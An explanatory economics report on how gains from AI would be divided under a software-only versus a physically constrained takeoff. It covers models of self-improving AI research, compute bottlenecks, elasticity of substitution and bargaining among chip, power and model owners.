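# Who gains from AI when progress runs on software alone, and when physical infrastructure limits it

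## The two kinds of takeoff and who stands to gain

Artificial intelligence becomes more capable in two main ways. Developers find better algorithms, data and training methods, which let the same computer chips do more. Companies also build more and better chips, along with the data centres and power plants that run them. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI, after which capability could rise much faster, in a period called a takeoff. There are two kinds of takeoff, and they would probably benefit different people. A software-only takeoff would come from better algorithms, data and training methods, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. In a physically constrained takeoff, the pace would depend on how fast people or robots can build chips, data centres, power plants and factories, or put AI to use in the physical economy.

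AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models (the most capable of their day). Suppose one developer's researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, has then risen tenfold. The developer already has the chips, needs no outsider's permission and can have a better model within months. A tenfold gain is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about fifteen months.

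A developer whose model would be useful in hospitals may lack the chips to run it for them. It would then need a data centre, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting electricity can take longer. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the average wait for a 100-megawatt grid connection is seven years, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. New power plants also wait for connections. The typical American project built in 2024 took 55 months from its connection request to commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). Some data-centre builders avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site, Quartz (2026) reported.

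Hospitals then have to agree to use the AI. In 2023 England's health service set up a £21 million fund to bring AI into chest diagnostics at 66 hospital trusts. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Managers expected to agree contracts by November 2023, but in the three regional networks the researchers studied most closely, contracts were signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. Staff still made every decision themselves and looked at the AI's reading only after doing their own.

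A developer that advances through better algorithms needs almost no agreement from outsiders. If it also needs a site, a grid connection and a hospital's cooperation, the people who control each one can delay it and might demand payment to let it proceed.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sorts intelligence explosions by what AI would have to improve, and describes three feedback loops. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast AI progress driven by AI itself, which is close to what takeoff means here.

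In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and post-training enhancements (changes to a model after its main training). The improved models then do the next round of research. The central example is a frontier developer that automates all its research and engineering. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though post-training changes take much less time.

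The chip technology loop covers the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In this loop, AI takes over that work and existing factories produce better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take roughly a year, based on how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled.

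Chip production is the slowest loop because a new factory takes years to build. In this loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows, not just their quality.

The authors expect AI to automate the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can observe their own staff and generate their own training data. In chip research, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms other than AI developers. Testing an idea also often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

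They derive three kinds of intelligence explosion from this. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips from existing factories, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. Each speeds up only if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output, and they put the odds of that at about even for software alone.

The software explosion is the software-only takeoff, and the full-stack explosion is a physically constrained one. The AI-technology explosion falls somewhere between them because it needs new chips but no new factories. Davidson and Hadshar extend the physically constrained kind beyond chips to an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

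### Who would control each kind

Davidson and colleagues then ask who would have power over AI development in each case, and how concentrated that power would be. Their answers, slightly condensed:

| Kind of explosion | Who controls it | Countries likely involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and of the algorithms | The US | Potentially very high |
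| AI-technology | The same owners, though companies along the semiconductor supply chain have indirect influence | The US, together with allies such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Lower |
| Full-stack | Owners of chips and algorithms, of the semiconductor supply chain and of many parts of the industrial base | The US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Low, with power broadly spread |

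The reasoning behind the software row is that whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms improves fastest. Most AI chips are in the US, and most frontier developers are American. If the explosion is large enough, the leader could pull so far ahead that power ends up with one country or even one company. A full-stack explosion also needs mines, construction firms and energy producers, which many countries have. The authors think it would favour places that can expand industry quickly under permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

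This argument is based on who owns the inputs and includes no model of prices or bargaining, which is a serious limitation when the question is who gains money rather than power. A chip factory needs both concrete and lithography machines. If dozens of firms sell concrete, competition keeps its price near cost, however badly the factory needs it. A sole seller of lithography machines could charge far above cost. So a long list of participants doesn't tell us how they would divide the income. Similarly, in the software row, a developer with a brilliant algorithm and four close rivals may pass most of the benefit on to its customers.

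The table also omits the hospital, because a hospital that takes an extra year to sign a contract doesn't slow AI research and so has no place in any of the three loops. But it does decide whether anyone earns money from AI in its wards. The "broadly spread" entry may also stop being true. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined through physical expansion.

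### The claimants

The parties who could claim a share of the gains are, in rough order along the supply chain:

1. Chip makers, such as Nvidia, which design AI chips and sell them.
2. Chip factories, such as TSMC's, together with the firms that equip them.
3. Data-centre owners, who house the chips and often rent out computing time.
4. Power suppliers, including generating companies, grid operators and the makers of large transformers, most of whom need two to four years to deliver one.
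5. AI developers, who train models and sell access to them.
6. Deployment channels, the routes by which AI reaches its users. A cloud marketplace is one, and so is an operating system, a business software suite or a licensed profession such as medicine.
7. Business customers, who use AI to cut costs or sell something new, and who keep whatever their own competitors do not force them to pass on.
8. Consumers, who may pay less or get something better for the same price.
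9. Workers, both those whose jobs AI can do and those, like electricians on a data-centre site, whom a building boom makes scarce.
10. Governments, which can tax nearly everyone above.

The first four are infrastructure owners. Money mostly flows up the list. The hospital pays a software supplier, who pays an AI developer, who pays for computing time, and that revenue pays for chips and power. One claimant's income is therefore often another's cost. Some companies also appear several times. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models, runs a cloud marketplace and controls a phone operating system, so its shareholders would be about as well off if profit shifted from its models to its chips.

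"Gain" can mean income (wages, profits, rents and tax receipts), consumer surplus or power over others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $100 a month for an AI model and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $80. If the price of the same model drops to $10, the user gains another $10 a month, which appears in the developer's accounts only as lost revenue. Power over others is the kind of gain Davidson and colleagues had in mind. It doesn't always accompany income, since a developer could sell at a loss and still decide who gets its best model, while a very profitable chip factory could have no say in what its chips do. From here on, this report mainly covers income and consumer surplus, and discusses power where it affects who gets paid.

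### Rent, complements and bottlenecks

Economists use "rent" for income above what is needed to keep an asset or worker in its present use. Suppose a data-centre site with a working grid connection costs its owner $10 million a year, including a normal return on the investment, and a developer facing a seven-year queue for power offers $30 million a year for it. The extra $20 million is rent. Developers do have reason to pay for faster access to power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes from a model of data-centre returns that the speed of getting power matters most, and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. Such rent lasts only as long as the scarcity does. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues similarly that concentrated ownership of computing power as a whole matters for distribution only when the chips earn persistent rents, as they would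 under a hard limit on capacity.

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as with chips and electricity. They are substitutes when one can replace the other, as an on-site gas turbine can replace a grid connection. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

AI research has its own complements, labour and computing power. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is wasted without ideas worth testing. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling the labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by about 46%, while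 doubling both inputs doubles it. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is the border between complements and substitutes. If the elasticity were lower, a shortage of chips would limit the gains from extra labour sooner.

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however abundant the other inputs become. English hospitals provide an example. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial with 93,326 X-rays, in which AI moved suspicious images to the front of the queue on some days and not on others. Radiologists' median reporting time fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal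 chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* that the health service "simply could not respond at the same pace". Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists.

Probably no one earned rent from that delay. A public hospital does not auction its scanner appointments, so the hours saved at the reporting stage were mostly wasted. Private owners of a bottleneck, by contrast, could earn rent from it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that the slowest-growing essential input will be physical capital, such as computing power and robots, and that its share of income will gradually rise towards 100%. If so, physical limits could leave most people with very little unless they own some of that capital.

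### Between the two ends

Software-only and physically constrained takeoff are two ends of a scale, and AI progress today is somewhere in the middle. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an informed guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data contributing the rest. Even algorithmic progress requires chips, because researchers have to run experiments.

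The balance between software and physical infrastructure could also change during a takeoff. In a "bumpy" scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute (the quantity of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) about a thousandfold, then slows down, and slower growth through chips and factories follows. In their "gradual" scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so acceleration depends on factories from the start. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, which is enough to shorten the later delays in building chips and factories. An AI developer's bargaining position would differ greatly among the three.

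Analysts already disagree about how much of the current speed-up comes from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor unaided. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. METR is an outside group that had unusual access to the company, but other outsiders cannot easily check its estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers has every reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If METR is right, Anthropic got most of its speed-up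 from models it already owned, whereas Tadepalli's estimate implies that it had to pay infrastructure owners for much of it.

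## Whether AI can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose chip makers stopped deliveries tomorrow and AI developers had only the chips they already have. If AI systems could still make better AI, and do it faster each year, the leading developer would have little reason to pay infrastructure owners for more capacity. If progress became very slow instead, further gains in capability would have to wait until new chips were made. Who gets paid therefore depends a good deal on how far software can advance AI by itself, although owners of existing chips might do well in either case.

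### When better software speeds itself up

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to adapt it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. The amount by which A rises in a given time is then

δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where

- δ is the productivity of a single researcher.
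- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work side by side. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. At lower values they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Now let AI systems do the research. If each AI researcher needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives

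growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only A changes on the right side of the equation. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%. With β = 1, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. More chips would raise the growth rate in both cases, but λ and β would still determine whether it rises or falls as efficiency improves.

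Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and each later doubling is faster than the last.

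The same report examines the value of λ/β, the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate only if this value is above 1. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these are above 1, but not by enough to establish whether progress would accelerate. The computer vision estimate also measures research effort only by the number of researchers, who were getting more computing power over the same years, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the added computing power.

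AI improves in steps, because developers have to train a new model before it can do the next round of research. When λ is above β, the equation implies that efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord proves that improvement in steps can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. Training runs probably can't get that short. Progress could still be faster than exponential, and the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind could still widen.

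### The chips that experiments need

The growth law leaves out experiments. A million AI researchers with a million ideas would have to queue for the same chips to test them, and many sceptics of a software-only takeoff think this would stop it early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the objection into a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

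Y = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, each measured relative to today's level. The two inputs, K and L, have equal weight. ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so the inputs are complements when ρ is negative.

Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is −0.2, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks to nothing, which leaves Y = (½)^(−5) = 32. So unlimited AI researchers, however clever, would speed up progress at most about 32 times. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

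| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Even that pace wouldn't last, since ideas would keep getting harder to find. But those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software-only takeoff would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of workers getting smarter.

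If progress could speed up at most 32 times, that ceiling would matter much more late in a takeoff than early on. With the ceiling (ρ = −0.2), 100 times as much labour makes progress 6 times faster, compared with 10 times faster without one (ρ = 0). A million times as much labour makes progress 24 times faster with the ceiling, compared with 1,000 times faster without it.

The strongest reply to the objection is that better software also reduces the number of chips each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a test that used to need a thousand chips needs five hundred, so a fixed stock of chips supports twice as many tests as well as twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. If the chips needed per experiment fall at the same rate as the chips needed per AI researcher, the ceiling disappears and the outcome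 again depends on whether λ exceeds β.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these need more computing power as models grow. Forethought responds that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. It argues that this would have slowed algorithmic progress if the sceptics were right, but that progress did not slow.

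That history may not carry over to a world where the number of chips stops growing. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If much past progress came from such algorithms, developers needed growing training runs to benefit from it. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software-only takeoff but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that developers may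 have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If chips can replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

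When the model counts raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version of the model instead counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive even relative to wages, and the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

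The two answers lead to opposite forecasts. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β. At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β, which is harder to satisfy. Below 1, if experiments don't come to need less compute, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

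Neither estimate is very reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most of those years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, even in the version meant to test how much those experiments matter. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could overturn both. And when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, the estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

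Forecasters lack a good value for the elasticity, and their ranges are wide. The bottleneck paper from Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also hold computing power fixed. They suggest that, once AI has automated its own research, progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than the recent pace, and possibly more than 10 times faster, but not 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

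### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity. They ask how much one generation of AI improves the next, whatever the reason. Acceleration sustains itself on fixed inputs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors use a value of 1.
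2. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and use a value of 6.5.
3. The response of research effort to capability, meaning how much more research a developer gets done when its AI scores one point higher.

Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so a one-point gain in a model's score has to make research at least 15% more productive for the software loop to be self-sustaining. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop would meet this test if switching to the newer model had made its research at least that much more productive.

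One rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. But the latest points may be worth more than 9%, because that figure is an average over more than a year in which each new point probably helped more than the last.

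The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If so, and if research effort still triples each year, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out that the loop is already close to sustaining itself.

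Other evidence suggests that AI agents doing research run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human labour kept bringing gains. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. If AI improves only some of the steps in training, progress could come in a spurt that ends when the other steps take up most of the training time.

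The newest measurements come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

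Doubling the pace of research is a striking result, but it could be a one-time gain rather than the start of self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic also wasn't limited to a fixed stock of chips, so the assessment can't show what would have happened under that limit.

Progress at OpenAI has sped up as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models, before the later stages of training, predict text from the company's own code. The error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better algorithms both reduce this error, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

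Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists computing power among the resources behind more capable models. Most of that computing power may go into experiments before the final training run, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024. A developer could therefore make most of its progress through better algorithms and still depend heavily on its chip supplier.

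### Better at AI research, or better at everything

An AI system that gets better at improving AI doesn't necessarily get better at work that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". The software loop needs only narrow abilities, which they think are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They think this acceleration would be concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming, mathematics and games.

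Broad capabilities could lag behind algorithms for lack of data. A developer can test a new training algorithm thousands of times a day on its own chips, but it can't find out overnight whether its model gave a hospital good advice about staffing. This adds another term to the acceleration condition, one that captures whether each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds more or less to broad capability than the one before. If each gain adds less, algorithms could improve ever faster with little effect on economic output.

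A developer in that position would have extraordinary research ability but a limited range of products to sell. Its income could still grow quickly, because software and mathematics are worth a lot of money, but most of the economy would gain little until the narrow abilities led to broader ones. That could happen suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that a narrow system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to make models that learn from very few examples or keep learning on the job.

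### When revenue buys more chips

In practice, developers don't have a fixed stock of chips, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model with a method from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. The method lists everything that can accumulate: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. For each pair, it calculates how much a 1% increase in one speeds up the accumulation of the other. The results form a matrix, and acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which is roughly the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

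Under some simplifying assumptions, this means that the strengths of the software loop, of spending on training compute and data, and of spending on computing power for research must add up to more than 1. If the 9% estimate is right, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the two spending loops would together have to contribute more than about 0.4. No one has yet measured them well enough to say whether they do.

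This kind of mixed acceleration could begin before software can sustain one alone, and different people would profit from it. The software loop costs the developer little beyond the chips it already has, whereas the spending loops require it to pay infrastructure owners out of its revenue. The single-company version of the model assumes that the company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, which is reasonable for a small buyer. When several large developers spend fast-growing revenue on chips from the same few suppliers, the price will probably rise, and part of the developers' gains from better software will go to the suppliers.

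## Why the scarcer input earns more of the income

Infrastructure owners' share of the gain from better software depends on how easily software can replace infrastructure and on how many competitors software developers and infrastructure owners each have.

### Ten times the software on the same infrastructure

Suppose AI services need software (S) and infrastructure (K), meaning chips, data centres and power. Let Y be the value of the services they produce together:

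Y = [½ × S^ρ + ½ × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This formula has the same form as the research formula in the previous section, but its output is something customers buy. The elasticity of substitution is again 1/(1−ρ), and better software counts as more software.

We assume each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Firms that compete for inputs tend to pay about that much, because a firm that paid less would lose the input to a rival. With this formula, the payments add up exactly to total output, Y.

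At the start, S and K both equal 1. Output is 1, and software and infrastructure earn 0.50 each. Then software improves tenfold while infrastructure stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Software's income | Infrastructure's income | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1.65 | 9% |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 1.07 | 1.70 | 39% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 3.29 | 1.04 | 76% |

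With an elasticity of 0.5, the two inputs are complements and infrastructure is the bottleneck. Even unlimited software could raise output only to 2. The value of another unit of software falls from 0.50 before the improvement to less than 0.02 after it, because there is hardly any infrastructure left for it to work with. Software owners have ten times as much to sell at about a thirtieth of the price, so their income falls by two thirds. Infrastructure owners earn more than three times as much as before, even though they supply the same amount.

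With an elasticity of 2, software can do much of what infrastructure did, and software owners receive 76% of a much larger output. But infrastructure owners still earn twice as much as before. They gain in every row of the table, and the elasticity mainly determines whether software owners gain too.

Better software raises its owners' income only if software's share of total income is greater than 1 minus the elasticity. A derivation in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) implies that when an input grows by 1%, its share of income changes by ρ × (1 − share) percent. Output grows by a percentage equal to the share, and the sum of the two is the percentage change in the input's income. With an elasticity of 0.5, the threshold is a share of 50%, which is where software started, so any improvement lowers its owners' income. With an elasticity of 0.83, the threshold is 17%. In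 that case, software's income rises until there is 3,125 times as much software as at the start, and falls after that, even though output continues to grow towards its ceiling of 32.

When every farm has a good harvest, the price of grain falls by a larger percentage than the harvest grew, so farmers earn less in total. Each farmer still wants a good harvest, because one farm is too small to affect the price. Likewise, a developer earns more if it alone improves its software and less if only its rivals do, so they all improve, and the price falls so much that their combined income falls too. By contrast, a single company that owned all the software, facing an elasticity of 0.5 and charging all customers one price, would earn most by selling exactly as much as before and leaving the improvement unused.

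The results so far apply to software that does more. Much algorithmic progress instead reduces the number of chips needed for the same work, which has the effect of enlarging the chip stock and so raises K in the formula. If effective infrastructure rises tenfold while S stays at 1, the result at an elasticity of 0.5 is reversed, and infrastructure owners earn 0.17 while software owners earn 1.65. A chip owner should therefore welcome a model that can do new kinds of work and worry about one that does the old work on a tenth of the chips, though real improvements usually do some of each.

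The formula also separates the owners of existing chips from the owners of algorithms, whom Davidson and colleagues' table grouped together. A developer that rents chips and the owner of those chips could have opposite interests.

### Are software and infrastructure complements?

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) argue from physics in *Hardware and Software* that hardware and software must be complements. All production needs physical action, which takes energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. Neither is useful alone. "Hardware" performs the action and includes machines, computing power and human muscle. "Software" provides the instructions and includes computer programs and human thought. A person and a program can replace each other as sources of instructions, but no quantity of instructions can replace the action.

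This is a good argument that the elasticity is below 1 for the economy as a whole, but Growiec and colleagues call its value an open question. They expect some substitution, since a firm can often get the same result with more resources and less efficient code, or the reverse. The value matters because software owners lose two thirds of their income at 0.5 but double it at 0.83. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle the question, since they cover substitution between researchers and computing power inside AI companies.

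The elasticity probably also rises when people have more time to adjust. A hospital that runs out of computing capacity this afternoon can do little about it, but a developer with a year to prepare can build a smaller model that does nearly the same job. Infrastructure owners would therefore be in their strongest position just after a sudden improvement in software.

### How many rivals each side has

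The theory that inputs are paid their marginal products assumes markets with many buyers and sellers. AI markets have few of either, so the number of competitors can affect what an input earns as much as its scarcity does.

Suppose a project worth 100 needs one infrastructure owner and any one of three equally good developers. One way to divide the 100 is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The four parties arrive one at a time, and each receives the average of what its arrival adds across all possible orders. The infrastructure owner adds 100 unless it arrives first, because then there is no developer yet. It arrives first in a quarter of the orders, so it receives 75. A developer adds 100 only if the owner arrives first and that developer arrives second. This happens in one of every twelve orders, so each developer receives about 8.3.

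Price competition would leave the developers with less. If two developers ask for 8.3, the third can ask for 5 and win the whole project. Equally good developers would keep undercutting each other until they earned nothing beyond their costs, and the infrastructure owner would keep the full 100. The Shapley value is closer to the result of a negotiation in which the developers have some bargaining power, perhaps because they refuse to undercut each other.

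The result reverses when the model is the scarce input. One developer with a model that nobody can match, facing three owners of identical data centres, would get 75 by the Shapley value and 100 under price competition. The physical requirements are the same in both cases, since the project is worth nothing unless it has a model and a data centre.

A developer loses the most income when its first rival appears. A sole developer and a sole infrastructure owner each get 50 from a project worth 100. When a second developer appears, the first one's share drops to 16.7, and with ten developers each gets less than 1. If the only three developers merged, their combined share would double from 25 to 50. A developer can also keep more of the income by having a better model than its rivals. If its model makes the project worth 100 and the next best makes it worth 80, it can keep up to 20 even under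 fierce price competition.

The division changes again if the project also needs electricity from a sole supplier, which adds a second physical bottleneck. By the Shapley value, the two sole suppliers then get 45 each, and the three developers share the remaining 10. In this example, physical limits spread the gains only to another owner of something scarce, and the developers get less. If ten power companies could supply the electricity equally well, the need for it would change the division much less.

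The number of owners can reverse the formula's result. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is zero if either input is missing. So if one company owned all the software and another owned all the infrastructure, the Shapley value would split the output of 1.82 equally, at 0.91 each. The software company would earn almost twice what it earned before the improvement. Competing software owners would earn a total of 0.17 with the same inputs.

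### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern for whole industries, now called Baumol's cost disease. Productivity in farming and manufacturing rose much faster than in services such as nursing or teaching. Since a nurse could take a factory job instead, hospitals had to raise pay roughly in line with factories, even though each nurse could care for hardly any more patients than before. Care became more expensive relative to food and manufactured goods, and people didn't buy enough extra food to make up for its falling price. The industries that improved fastest therefore shrank as a share of the economy.

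Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks that complement each other, some done by machines and the rest by people. Growth is then limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

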